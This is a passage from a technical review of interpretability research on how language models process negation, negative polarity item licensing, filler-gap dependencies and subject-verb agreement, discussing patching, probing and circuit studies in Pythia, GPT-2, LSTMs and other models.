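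Arora and colleagues found these positions by intervening on a single direction in the residual stream, which they trained to change the model's prediction as much as possible. This technique, called distributed alignment search, can mislead because it can affect the prediction much more than a real change from "The" to "No" does. Replacing the whole vector at the best position in each layer gave an average log-odds score of 4.41, which multiplies the odds of "any" against "some" by about 80, whereas the trained direction scored 10.51. The technique even had an effect in a model that had not yet learned anything.

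A linear probe also supports the hops. It learns to tell the two kinds of sentence apart without seeing the model's predictions, and it picked out largely the same positions as important in each layer. An even simpler direction, the average difference between the two sets of vectors, scored 4.33, which is 98% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. One direction is trivially enough at the licensor, where the only two vectors are those for "No" and "The". But the score is averaged over every layer, including those where the best position is further along, so the signal must stay close to a single direction as it moves.

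The signal's stop at "that" suggests an easy way for a model to respect scope. In "The athlete that loved no ministers has landed", the distractor "no" comes after "that", and information only flows from left to right, so "no" can't affect the vector at "that". If the licensing signal at "has" came from "that", the distractor wouldn't affect it, and the model wouldn't need to represent the sentence as a tree. This is speculative because Arora and colleagues always put "no" on the main subject, and "has" could still attend to a distractor directly.

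### Negation heads in GPT-2 small

Work on negation names more specific components. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates about capitals, abilities, jobs and so on. For each pair they computed a negation effect score (NES) for one target word t:

NES = log p(t | affirmative) − log p(t | negated)

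A negative score counts as success and a positive one as failure. By this standard, GPT-2 small failed on all of the sentences about capitals, 60% of those about abilities and 25% of those about driving vehicles.

This convention is hard to defend for true statements. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.40 after "The capital of France is" and 0.05 after "The capital of France is not". The score is ln 8 = 2.08, which counts as a failure, even though a model that handles "not" correctly should make "Paris" less likely. The average score for capitals was 2.04. Some of the counted failures may therefore be successes, and the size of a score is easier to interpret than its label.

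To locate the heads, Al Mofael and colleagues ran the model on negated sentences about abilities and inserted activations from the affirmative versions at the last token. The largest effects came from layers 4 to 6, especially head 11 in layer 5 (L5H11) and head 4 in layer 4 (L4H4). Inserting these heads' affirmative activations raised the NES. Zeroing the top heads also raised it, for all five forms of negation tested, including "cannot" and "never". Zeroing random heads made little difference.

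So these heads affect the prediction, but their role is unclear. Al Mofael and colleagues interpret the higher score as a drift towards the affirmative reading, but the formula implies a drift away from it. If patching turned the negated run fully into the affirmative one, the two probabilities would be equal and the NES would be 0. The average for sentences about abilities is 0.96 before patching, so patching the affirmative activation into a head that carries the effect of "not" should usually lower the score. Patching L5H11 and L4H4 raised it, which means the target became even less probable after the negation. Heads that lower the score would be better candidates for carrying the signal.

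The effect also changed direction on xNot360, a separate set of 360 sentence pairs. Zeroing the top eight heads lowered the mean NES from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting their affirmative activations raised it to 0.764. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads favour affirmative facts in the templates but amplify words such as "not" in natural text. However, a change of 0.007 is less than 1% of the score, which is weak evidence for a reversal and better evidence that heads chosen on one set of templates may hardly matter on other data.

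The study did not trace the MLP blocks, and it leaves polarity items to future work.

### Negation in larger models

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces more of the signal's path in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It uses 648 pairs of prompts, with negated versions such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama, attention moves information about "not" to "amphibian" in the first few layers. By layer 4, a simple classifier can use the vector at "amphibian" to predict almost without error whether the phrase is negated.

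Attention around layer 14 then carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the last token. For "not a gas", for example, the output of these layers favours the word "solid". Zhou and colleagues found words related to the negated phrase among the output's top ten words in over 80% of prompts. To test this step causally, they stopped attention in those layers from reading anything except the first token and the current one, and accuracy dropped sharply.

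The evidence for the last step is weaker. MLP blocks from about layer 17 to layer 25 appear to promote the answer. To see how, Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They searched about 20 prompts by hand and found features that promote suitable words in eight of them.

This route has broadly the same stages as the one for licensing: early processing near the negative word, a transfer by attention in the middle layers, and MLP blocks at the end. The similarity makes the licensing outline more plausible, but the two tasks require different information at the last token. The model has to combine "not" with the meaning of "amphibian" to complete the amphibian sentence, whereas licensing "any" only requires a signal that a licensor has scope over the position.

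Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, looked for negation as a direction in the residual stream instead of a set of heads. They averaged the difference in activations between 150 negated sentences and their affirmative versions, then added or subtracted this direction while a model translated. In Gemma 3 4B, adding the English direction put a negation into 98% of translations of affirmative English sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from 88% of translations of negated ones. In each of three models with available sparse autoencoders, a single feature was enough to control negation across languages.

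Their intervention changes every word of the source sentence at once, so it can't show where the scope of a negation ends. It could still be used to study licensing. If adding the same direction to "The guests have liked" made "any" more probable, that would be evidence that licensing uses the model's general representation of negation. If it had no effect, "any" might depend on a separate signal from the word "no".

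### Why sensitivity to negation is not licensing

A model needs to recognise "no" and "not" to license NPIs correctly, but a head that responds only to negation would not help with much of the task, because "if", "only" and "fastest" also license "any" without making the sentence negative.

Such a head could also wrongly make "any" more likely after a distractor, as in the "managers" sentences from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. The negation studies above compared sentences that contain a negative word with sentences that don't, so none of them tested whether its heads or features distinguish a licensor from a distractor.

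A model's output can also show one of these abilities without the other. Zhou and colleagues found that, across six models, negation shifted the odds between two answers in the right direction for 95% to 98% of pairs. Yet the models preferred the right answer for only 45% to 58% of negated prompts. They produced errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird", partly because attention in later layers promoted words that normally go with "fly". Blocking attention to earlier words in those layers raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%.

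Pythia 1B, a much smaller model, chose correctly between "any" and "some", or between "ever" and "never", at least 97% of the time. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but licensing may well be the easier task. "No" makes "any" acceptable after almost every subject and verb, whereas the effect of "not" on an answer depends on what it negates. A model could learn where "any" belongs without learning to draw the right conclusions from "not".

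### Links that remain untested

The best-supported part of the licensing route is the movement of a signal from "no" to later words in Pythia 1B, which two studies found using different methods and sentences. Much less is known about what the signal represents when it leaves the licensor. It could represent the particular word, negation in general, or something that "no" shares with "if" and "only". Patching from one context into another would help to separate these possibilities. For example, researchers could insert a head's output from a conditional into a sentence without a licensor and see whether "any" becomes more probable.

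The link from the licensor's MLP blocks to particular attention heads is also untested in the published maps. Hanna and colleagues' method scores such connections, but they applied it to other models and only to "no". The component maps don't include distractors either, so they can't show where the model determines scope. Adding pairs with "no" in the relative clause would identify the heads that are sensitive to scope. Each of those heads either determines scope itself or receives a signal that already reflects it, and patching its inputs separately could show which.

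The later MLP blocks might promote "any" and "ever" through one shared feature or through separate ones. "Any" usually starts a noun phrase and "ever" modifies a verb, so the two words fit into different places in a sentence. Kumon and Yanaka's published maps don't separate them. Scoring each word separately where both are possible, such as after "Only the boys have", would show whether the same blocks promote both.

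## Whether models compute one licensing property or several

The signal from a licensor could be general or specific to that licensor. A model might compute a single property of the context, such as whether it is downward entailing, and make "any" and "ever" more probable wherever that property holds. Or it might learn a separate rule for each kind of context, such as "no", "if" or superlatives. Both kinds of model could classify the same sentences correctly, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy alone.

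People seem to use something like a single property shared across licensing contexts. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which a person's willingness to infer "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies" from "Mary didn't eat cookies" predicted how acceptable they found "Mary didn't eat any cookies". The paper argues that language models make a similar connection. Kumon and Yanaka doubt this for transformers, because their patching maps differed between contexts.

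### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses make different predictions about three kinds of experiment.

Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a label from a model's internal vectors. Suppose researchers train a probe to distinguish licensed from unlicensed contexts using sentences with "no", "only" and "whether", then test it on conditionals. The probe should still work if the model represents one shared property, but should do little better than guessing if the model has separate rules.

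In a retraining experiment, researchers delete every sentence in which "if" licenses an NPI, keep the other sentences with "if", and train a new model. If the model computes one property shared by all licensors, it could learn from ordinary conditionals that "if" has that property, and so give "ever" a higher probability after "if" than after "while". We would not expect this difference from a model that learns a separate rule for each licensor.

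If a model computes one licensing property for all contexts, a signal patched from a conditional should also work in a sentence built to test superlatives, whereas the patch should fail if the model uses separate rules. A shared property would also make it more likely that the same components matter in every context, but it doesn't require this, because different components could compute the same property.

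### The case for a shared property

Jumelet and colleagues studied LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one word at a time and update a fixed-length vector, the hidden state, from which they predict the next word. Each of their LSTMs had two layers, 71 million parameters and a hidden state of 650 numbers, and was trained on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia.

The test sentences came from a dataset by Alex Warstadt and colleagues that covers nine licensing contexts. Each licensed sentence has a near-identical partner without the licensor, such as "Only the boys had ever" and "Even the boys had ever". Jumelet and colleagues trained linear probes to tell the two apart from the hidden state just before the NPI. A probe trained on all nine contexts was right 97% of the time. It could have learned nine unrelated cues, so Jumelet and colleagues also trained probes on eight contexts and tested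 them on the ninth.

The table gives those results and the models' own NPI judgements. A judgement is correct if the NPI is more probable in the licensed sentence than in its unlicensed partner, so guessing would score 50% throughout.

| Licensing context | Probe trained on the other eight | Judgements after normal training | Judgements after training without this context's NPIs |
|---|---|---|---|
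| Adverbs ("rarely") | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| Conditionals | 81% | 80% | 65% |
| Negative determiners | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Sentential negation | 91% | 82% | 69% |
| "Only" | 94% | 84% | 74% |
| Quantifiers ("every") | 78% | 79% | 69% |
| Embedded questions | 93% | 85% | 83% |
| Simple questions | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| Superlatives | 66% | 76% | 72% |

The probes generalised well to five contexts, moderately to three and poorly to superlatives. The result for conditionals is an average over models that differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

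The next step was to compare the probe with the part of the model that predicts NPIs. The LSTM computes the logit of a word t from the hidden state h, using a vector d_t that it has learned for that word. The probe computes its score from the same hidden state, using its own vector w:

logit(t) = d_t · h + b_t

probe score = w · h + c

Here b_t and c are constants. If w and the vector for "any" point in similar directions, moving the hidden state along w makes the probe more confident that the context is downward entailing and also raises the logit of "any". Jumelet and colleagues ranked all 50,000 words in the vocabulary by how closely their vectors aligned with w. The median rank of 11 NPIs, including "any", "ever" and "yet", was 9. The median would have been 6 if those NPIs had taken the top 11 places, and about 25,000 if w were unrelated to them.

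That result comes from the probe trained on all nine contexts. Probes trained on a single context aligned less well, with a median rank of 14 for adverbs, 449 for "only", 1,248 for superlatives and 14,124 for simple questions. The NPI vectors therefore seem to align best with what the contexts have in common.

The researchers ran two retraining experiments to test where this connection comes from. In one, they removed every sentence containing any of 40 NPIs from the training data and trained new models. Probes on these models still scored 95% across all contexts, and held-out accuracy stayed similar for most contexts. So a model can learn to group these contexts together with almost no NPIs in its training data.

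In the other, they removed NPIs from one context at a time. The last column of the table shows the results. Accuracy fell by about 8 points on average but stayed above chance in every context. This is the best evidence for a shared property, because if the models had learned a separate rule for each context, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. But accuracy on conditionals fell from 80% to 65%, which halved its margin over chance, so the models had apparently learned much of what they knew about "if" from examples with "if".

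Superlatives don't fit the pattern. Probes trained on other contexts did worst on them, yet removing their NPIs from the training data lowered performance by only 4 points. If the shared signal explained why judgements survive retraining, the drop should have been larger. The models may have used another cue for superlatives, or the filter may have missed some superlatives that license NPIs.

### What a probe shows

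A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information from a model's vectors, but not that the model uses that information. For example, the vectors of the models trained without NPIs distinguished the two kinds of context, but these models could not have learned to predict "any" or "ever" from that distinction because neither word appeared in their training data.

Comparing the probe with the NPI vectors gives some evidence that the model uses the signal, but it can't show how the model computed it. The probe was applied to the hidden state from which the LSTM predicts the next word. If the model had nine unrelated rules that each made "any" more probable, all nine would tend to push this state in the same direction. A probe could then generalise across contexts and align with the vector for "any", even though the model had never computed a shared property.

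The models trained without NPIs are evidence against this explanation, because they had no reason to learn rules for "any". The evidence is not conclusive, however. Jumelet and colleagues left expressions such as "a thing" and "a bit" off their list because these also have ordinary uses, so these models could still learn that certain phrases are more common in negative contexts.

The probe's dataset labels all nine contexts as downward entailing, although questions and "only" are doubtful cases. In practice, the labels mark contexts that license NPIs, so a probe trained on them could pick up downward entailment, nonveridicality or a statistical pattern with no name in linguistics. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the models learn which inferences are valid or rely on some other property that the contexts share.

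Retraining has a similar weakness. "Rarely" occurs in many of the same places as "never", so a model might accept "ever" after "rarely" because it treats the two words alike, without grouping either with "if". Removing NPIs from all the negative contexts at once would be a harder test. If a model could then learn from conditionals, questions and "only" that "not" licenses "ever", similarity between negative words would not explain the result.

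### How some contexts help the model learn others

*Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* treats the nine contexts as related learning tasks and tests whether learning one helps the model learn the others. It uses snapshots of the same kind of LSTM, taken after every 100 batches of training on the same Wikipedia corpus.

The models learned rare contexts from fewer examples than common ones. Simple questions licensed an NPI in about 10 of every 100,000 sentences, and sentential negation did so in 712. Across the nine contexts, a context's frequency correlated at 0.89 with the number of examples a model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. But this pattern would appear even without transfer between contexts. If a model mastered every context after 100,000 sentences, it would have seen about 10 examples in questions and 712 with negation.

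A second experiment dealt with part of this problem. For each context, the researchers built a corpus in which only that context licensed NPIs. They replaced sentences in which other contexts licensed an NPI with neutral sentences of the same length. For seven of the nine contexts, models trained on NPIs in all the contexts learned faster and ended up more accurate than models trained on NPIs in that context alone. Rarer contexts benefited more, with a correlation of 0.76.

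So examples from one context do help a model with others, but what it learns from them may not be a shared licensing property. A model also has to learn which words are NPIs and where they go in a sentence, and examples from any context can teach it that. The experiment also changed how many NPIs each model saw. By the published frequencies, the corpus for simple questions kept less than 1% of the licensed NPIs, while the one for sentential negation kept about half. This difference alone could explain some of the extra benefit for rare contexts. Varying the number of contexts while holding the number of NPIs constant would show how much.

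Newer work on transformers suggests that sharing during training is limited. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a behaviour, to find the 60,000 sentences that most supported each of 15 grammatical abilities. They excluded direct examples. For "only", they left out sentences with an NPI after "only" but could keep sentences such as "He has not ever lied".

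Retraining without the selected sentences reduced accuracy on "only" from 81.9% to 42.0%, whereas removing similar sentences at random gave 83.9%. Removing the selected sentences also reduced accuracy on sentential negation from 76.9% to 57.4%, and on simple questions from 31.0% to 3.7%. Much of the models' accuracy in these contexts therefore came from training on sentences that were not direct examples of them.

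If the three contexts depended on one property, the same sentences should tend to support all of them. Dai and colleagues grouped the 15 abilities by the sentences they shared. The subject-verb agreement tests formed one group and the pronoun binding tests formed another, but the three NPI tests did not group together. The sentential negation test was instead grouped with a test that uses sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", which has negation but no NPI.

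This counts only weakly against a single property learned from the same evidence. The models never learned to handle NPIs in questions, so there was little knowledge about questions that other contexts could share. The low score is also partly due to the measure, which compared the probabilities of whole sentences. Wikipedia contains few questions, so a model may assign "Should I ever join?" a low probability from the first word. When Jumelet and colleagues compared only the probability of the NPI, the LSTMs scored 72% on simple questions.

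### Differences between NPIs

The single-property hypothesis also has to account for different NPIs being acceptable in different contexts. *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy* (DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) tested 89 transformers, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 576 sentences covering eight NPIs in nine contexts. "Any" (before a noun) and "ever" are acceptable in all nine contexts, but "anymore" is acceptable in only two. "Exactly", as in "None of the students have exactly been getting good grades", is acceptable only under negation.

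A scale from weak to strong items doesn't fully capture these differences. "Yet" is acceptable with superlatives but not in questions with "which", and the reverse is true of the "any" in "any better". If both depended only on how strongly a context licenses NPIs, one would be acceptable everywhere the other is. A model that matches English speakers must therefore distinguish between individual items as well as between contexts.

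DeCarlo and colleagues tested this in models by measuring how much each context raised an NPI's log probability above its value in a sentence with no licensor, then correlating these differences with the human judgements. In models that predict text from left to right, correlations were generally above 0.5 for conditionals and embedded yes/no questions, but close to zero for embedded questions with "which". Models matched human judgements well for "ever" and much worse for "yet". Across all models, larger ones matched human judgements of the individual NPIs better, but within each type, this held only for encoder-decoder models, which read a whole passage before producing text.

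This variation could reflect separate rules, but a low correlation could also mean that a model applies one rule too uniformly. Only four of the eight NPIs are acceptable in questions with "which". A model that applied one rule to all eight, making them equally more probable, would have a correlation of zero in that context. Checking whether the model makes unacceptable NPIs more probable or fails to make acceptable ones more probable would separate the two explanations.

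The result for conditionals is more informative. They ranked at or near the top for every type of model, and DeCarlo and colleagues suggest this is because "if" is such a clear marker. This fits the LSTM results, where conditionals lost the most accuracy after retraining. Both results suggest that models learn a good deal about "if" as a particular word.

### Why the probing and patching results may both be right

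The LSTM results and Kumon and Yanaka's patching results come from very different experiments, which may explain why they appear to contradict each other. Pythia 1B has roughly 14 times as many parameters as the LSTMs and eight times as many layers. It is also a transformer, so its attention heads can attend directly to a licensor, and different heads can specialise in different licensors. An LSTM has to store all its information about earlier words in a fixed-size state, which may make it more likely to use a common representation for different licensors.

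The probe comparison also used 11 NPIs as output words, while the patching experiment used only "any" and "ever". This difference could matter if, for example, a general property explained "anything" and "anyone" better than "ever".

More importantly, the probes examined the hidden state at the end of the computation, while the patching maps show which components contribute along the way. Suppose one attention head responds to "no" and another to "if", but both add the same vector to the residual stream at the word before the NPI. The maps for the two contexts would show different heads even though later layers received the same signal. The model could therefore represent the same property in both contexts while using different heads to compute it.

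The top-scoring MLP blocks in Kumon and Yanaka's maps also differed between contexts, which makes it less likely that all contexts produce the same signal before those blocks act on it. The signals could still converge later in the model, but the later they do, the harder it is to distinguish a shared property from separate rules that favour the same words.

A mixed account fits the results best. Models seem to learn something that several contexts share, since LSTMs can accept NPIs in a context where they have never seen one. They also learn facts about particular licensors, since they perform worse when the training data lacks examples of NPIs with those licensors. How much is shared probably depends on the model, and nobody has run both the LSTM retraining experiment and the patching experiment on the same model.

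### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test whether a model computes one licensing property or several by checking whether a signal from one context has the same effect in another. For each context in Pythia 1B, they would average the difference between the residual streams of licensed and unlicensed sentences at the word before the NPI. They would then add the resulting direction to unlicensed sentences from another context. If the superlative direction raised the log probability of "any" by 0.9 in unlicensed sentences from the conditional set, and the conditional's own direction raised it by 1.2, the transfer would be 75%.

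Kumon and Yanaka tried something similar for filler-gap dependencies. They trained a direction on all constructions but one and tested it on the one left out. These directions overfit their training sentences and did poorly on new vocabulary, so a simple average would be safer. Measuring the probability of an ordinary word such as "the" would also help check that the direction doesn't just make every noun phrase more likely.

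Transfer in the last layers would prove little, because all signals that promote "any" must look similar by then. Researchers could instead compute the direction from sentences where "ever" can come next and test it where "any" can. A signal that only promoted "ever" would have no effect on "any", but a general licensing signal should make "any" more likely. Removing the direction from licensed sentences would then show whether the model depends on it.

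The main possibilities would produce different results:

| What the model does | Probe works on a new context | Same heads matter in every context | Direction from another context raises "any" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes one property with the same heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computes one property with different heads | Yes | No | Yes |
| Represents a shared property but doesn't use it | Yes | Either | No |
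| Uses separate rules | Not before the last layers | No | Not before the last layers |

The LSTM study answers the probe question, and the Pythia study answers the question about heads. The last column matters most, but it is still empty for licensing.

Even successful transfer wouldn't show what the shared property is. "Every" would help to test for downward entailment, because only its first slot is downward entailing. A signal for downward entailment should be present before "ever" in "Every student who has ever failed" and absent before "ever" in "Every student has ever failed". "Perhaps" would help to test for nonveridicality, since it is nonveridical but doesn't license "ever".

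A more direct test would use inferences. Researchers could prompt a model to judge whether "The student ran" implies "The student ran fast", where the answer should be no, then add the licensing direction to the first sentence and repeat the prompt. If the direction represents downward entailment, adding it should make "yes" more probable. If "any" became more probable but the model's inferences didn't change, the direction would mark where NPIs can appear rather than represent downward entailment. Pythia 1B may be too weak at inference for a fair test, so this step would need a larger model.

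## How licensing differs from agreement and filler-gap dependencies

NPI licensing is one of several dependencies in which an early word limits what can come later. Researchers have traced two others in some detail, filler-gap dependencies and subject-verb agreement. A filler-gap dependency links a displaced phrase, the filler, to an empty position later in the sentence. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the verb has a gap where "her" would otherwise go. Subject-verb agreement links a verb to the number of its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". In all three cases, the model has to carry information past largely unrelated words. Pythia 1B seems to use partly different components for different NPI licensors, but this pattern does not hold for filler-gap dependencies.

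### Seven constructions and three heads

Kumon and Yanaka tested seven filler-gap constructions with the same model and patching method that they used for licensing. In each pair, one prompt contains a filler and the other has a replacement that leaves no gap. The examples below follow their templates:

| Construction | Start of the sentence, with filler / replacement | Next word with filler / replacement |
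|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | The man knows who / that the teacher liked | . / her |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | The boy wondered who / if the doctor admired | . / him |
| Main-clause question | Then, who / (nothing) did the girl choose | ? / them |
| Relative clause | The customer who / and the lady liked | was / me |
| Cleft | It was the man / clear that the boss scared | . / him |
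| Pseudo-cleft | Who / That the dancer is listening to | is / you |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the kid / (nothing) the guest hated | . / them |

The seven maps were similar. Early MLP blocks process the filler, and then a few attention heads in the middle layers copy the signal to the last word. Three heads stand out, which the paper calls 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, counting from zero). The score of the residual stream at the last word rises sharply around layer 7, where the first of these heads would deliver the signal. The licensing maps had no such heads in common.

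Some of this contrast may come from the test sentences. Five of the seven constructions have "who" as a possible filler, so heads that detect question words could account for part of the similarity. Clefts and topicalisation are better evidence, because their fillers are ordinary noun phrases. Licensors have much less in common on the surface, because "no", "if", "has" and "fastest" belong to different word classes. The licensing maps also use half as many examples, so they should differ more by chance. Still, these differences in the data are unlikely to explain the whole contrast, given how consistently the same heads turned up.

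Over training, Pythia 1B also came to depend on the same heads for rare constructions as for common ones, as with pseudo-clefts and embedded questions. Embedded questions are about 15 times as frequent as pseudo-clefts in a corpus of English web text, and the model learned them faster. By step 4,000, the residual-stream scores for embedded questions with "know" had roughly reached their final level, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000.

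Kumon and Yanaka also found shared, localised mechanisms in Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and in Gemma 3 1B and 12B. Models with more layers handled the dependency in earlier layers. The three Pythia 1B heads again had high scores in 20 natural sentences containing embedded questions. This shows that the heads matter outside the templates, but because the sample covered only one type of construction, it doesn't show whether the model also uses them for natural clefts or topicalised sentences.

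### What happens when the heads are stronger

Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the three heads also matter on sentences not built to reveal them. They multiplied the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and measured Pythia 1B's accuracy on BLiMP, which compares the probabilities of whole sentences. They kept only sentence pairs with equal numbers of tokens, because a difference in length can bias the comparison.

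Strengthening the heads improved accuracy on filler-gap items, or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. All but one of the sets with room to improve did better with each increase in the factor. Accuracy also improved on sentences with subject gaps, gaps after prepositions and gaps in a more distant clause, although the heads were identified using sentences with simpler object gaps.

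Agreement improved too, but only in sentences with a distractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that has the wrong number. Accuracy also rose noticeably on NPI licensing, binding, quantifiers and island effects (limits on where a gap can be). Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general, not just filler-gap dependencies. That could explain the gain on NPIs, since some BLiMP items differ only in whether "only" or "not" has scope over the NPI. Licensing may therefore share some components with filler-gap dependencies, even though its maps differ between contexts.

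The gain doesn't show that licensing normally depends on these heads. Strengthening a head may give it effects that it doesn't have at its usual strength. Kumon and Yanaka also report the gain for NPI licensing as a whole, not for the items that test scope. Turning the three heads off and measuring how far NPI accuracy falls would be a better test of whether licensing depends on them, because the factor of 0.8 only weakens them slightly.

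### Moving a filler-gap signal between constructions

Shared heads don't guarantee a shared signal, since one head can carry several kinds of information. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested the signal directly, mainly in Pythia 1.4B. They used distributed alignment search, the technique that trains a single direction in the residual stream to control a prediction. If a is the direction, b the vector in a sentence without a gap and s the vector in a sentence with one, the intervention is:

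new b = b + (a · s − a · b) a

This sets b's value along a to that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. For example, a direction trained on every construction except clefts should still make a model expect a gap in a cleft.

Transfer to the held-out construction was significantly stronger than to either of two controls, at every position in the single-clause sentences. One control was agreement. The other contrasted verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, so that the likely next words were the same as in the filler-gap pairs. If the trained direction had only made a full stop more probable, it would have worked on this control too. Results were similar in the larger Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

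The sharing was partial. Directions transferred less well between sentences about people and sentences about things, even within one construction. Directions from frequent constructions tended to transfer well, and rare constructions tended to benefit from transfer, though relative clauses transferred poorly to the others despite being common. Directions from single-clause sentences also lost much of their effect in the middle of two-clause sentences and recovered only towards the final verb. Kumon and Yanaka found that directions trained this way can also overfit.

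Each study makes up for a weakness in the other. Patching found the same heads without any training, while the trained directions show that a signal from one construction can work in another. Of these two kinds of evidence, licensing has only patching, and the top components differed.

### How Pythia 1B makes a verb agree

For agreement, researchers can follow the signal down to individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values inside an MLP block, of which each block in Pythia 1B has 8,192. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". It works as follows:

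1. The first MLP block probably works out that "keys" is plural. Yao and colleagues couldn't test this directly, because disabling that block disrupts the whole model.
2. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 strengthen the number signal at "keys". They are very active for plural subjects, but respond to singular subjects about as they do to words that aren't nouns. In effect they detect plurals and treat everything else as the default.
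3. Head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7) copies the signal to "cabinet", the last word before the verb.
4. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 use the signal at "cabinet" to change the probabilities of "is" and "are". Some of them promote the right form and others work against it.

The full model makes the right form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one, a log ratio of 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the log ratio to 0.76, so the circuit accounts for (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78% of the preference. Yao and colleagues also inserted the circuit's activations from the sentence whose subject had the opposite number. This changed the log ratio to −2.29, while changing the subject itself would have given −3.48, so the circuit produced (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83% of the full reversal.

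Nearly all of the head's contribution lies along one direction of its 256-dimensional output. Swapping that direction alone produced 71% of the reversal, and swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect.

The circuit also works on sentences that Yao and colleagues did not use to find it. It produced 80% of the reversal across object relative clauses and 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. However, it failed when they added an adverb to the templates. They chose some of the neurons by hand. They don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, since another head, L15H2, carries some of the signal.

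Agreement in other models can look similar. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that one head in Gemma 2B writes the subject's number along a single direction, which neurons in later MLP blocks read. Adding the direction found in English sentences switched Spanish verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. Two other Gemma models had a head with the same role. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, found circuits of 12 heads for the simplest sentences and 125 of the model's 144 heads for the most complex ones. The search added heads greedily and some of the resulting circuits performed poorly, so these counts may be due as much to the search method as to the model.

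The tests of agreement and licensing varied different things, so their results don't show that agreement has one circuit and licensing has many. Yao and colleagues changed what came between the subject and the verb, but the source of the signal was always a singular or plural noun. Kumon and Yanaka changed the source itself, from "no" to "if" to "fastest". A closer equivalent for licensing would keep "no" and vary the words after it, and it might show that the circuit for "no" is as stable as the one for number.

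Which heads a model uses for a task can also depend partly on chance in training. Pythia 1B had learned agreement by step 2,000, when it relied on two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, with little change in accuracy. Yao and colleagues also followed ten versions of Pythia 410M, trained from different random starting points, and none had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end. If a task can move between heads without changing the model's behaviour, finding different heads for two licensors doesn't show that the model treats them differently.

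L13H7 is also not one of the three filler-gap heads, and Yao and colleagues found that heads other than L13H7 and those in layer 15 contributed almost nothing. Yet strengthening the filler-gap heads improved agreement across distractors. Both results can be right, because patching misses any head that behaves the same way on both inputs. A head that only tracked structure would behave the same way on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and averaging its output over sentences built on one template would change little. Tests of number could therefore miss such a head even if it helped the model find the right subject.

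The licensing maps have the same limitation. "No guests have liked" and "The guests have liked" share their structure, so the maps would miss a head that processes this structure the same way in both sentences, even if it helps determine the scope of "no". Some components could therefore be common to all eight licensing contexts without appearing in any of the maps. The three filler-gap heads are candidates, since strengthening them also improved accuracy on NPI items.

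### Comparing 67 phenomena

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared many more phenomena, though in less detail. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters using all 67 BLiMP sets, each with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

A unit in their study is one number in the residual stream after a given layer. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers with 3,072 numbers each, or 86,016 units. For each set, they recorded every unit's activation at the last token, took its absolute value and computed a t-statistic for the difference between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They kept the top 1% of units (860 in this model).

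Each half of a set of sentences led to mostly the same units being selected, with an overlap of 63% to 95% across sets, compared with 1% for random choices. To test whether these units mattered, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set them to zero and measured accuracy on new sentences from the same set. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed the same number of random units.

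That average covers large differences between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B and 12.72 in Mistral 7B, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B. The gap between chosen and random units also shrank when activations were replaced with an average value instead of zero. Replacing the chosen units' activations this way lowered accuracy by 7.88 points, compared with 5.82 for random units. The replacement value was a single average for the whole model, not one for each unit. It was close to zero in five of the seven models, so the two interventions were nearly the same in those models, and most of the change probably came from GPT-2 XL and Gemma. The chosen units seem to matter in some models, but the evidence is weaker than the headline comparison suggests.

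Kryvosheieva and colleagues then measured how many units different sets had in common:

| Category | Number of sets | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("this key", "these keys") | 8 | 68.91% | 10.10% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | 40.29% | 9.47% |
| Anaphor agreement ("the girl … herself") | 2 | 23.10% | 7.78% |
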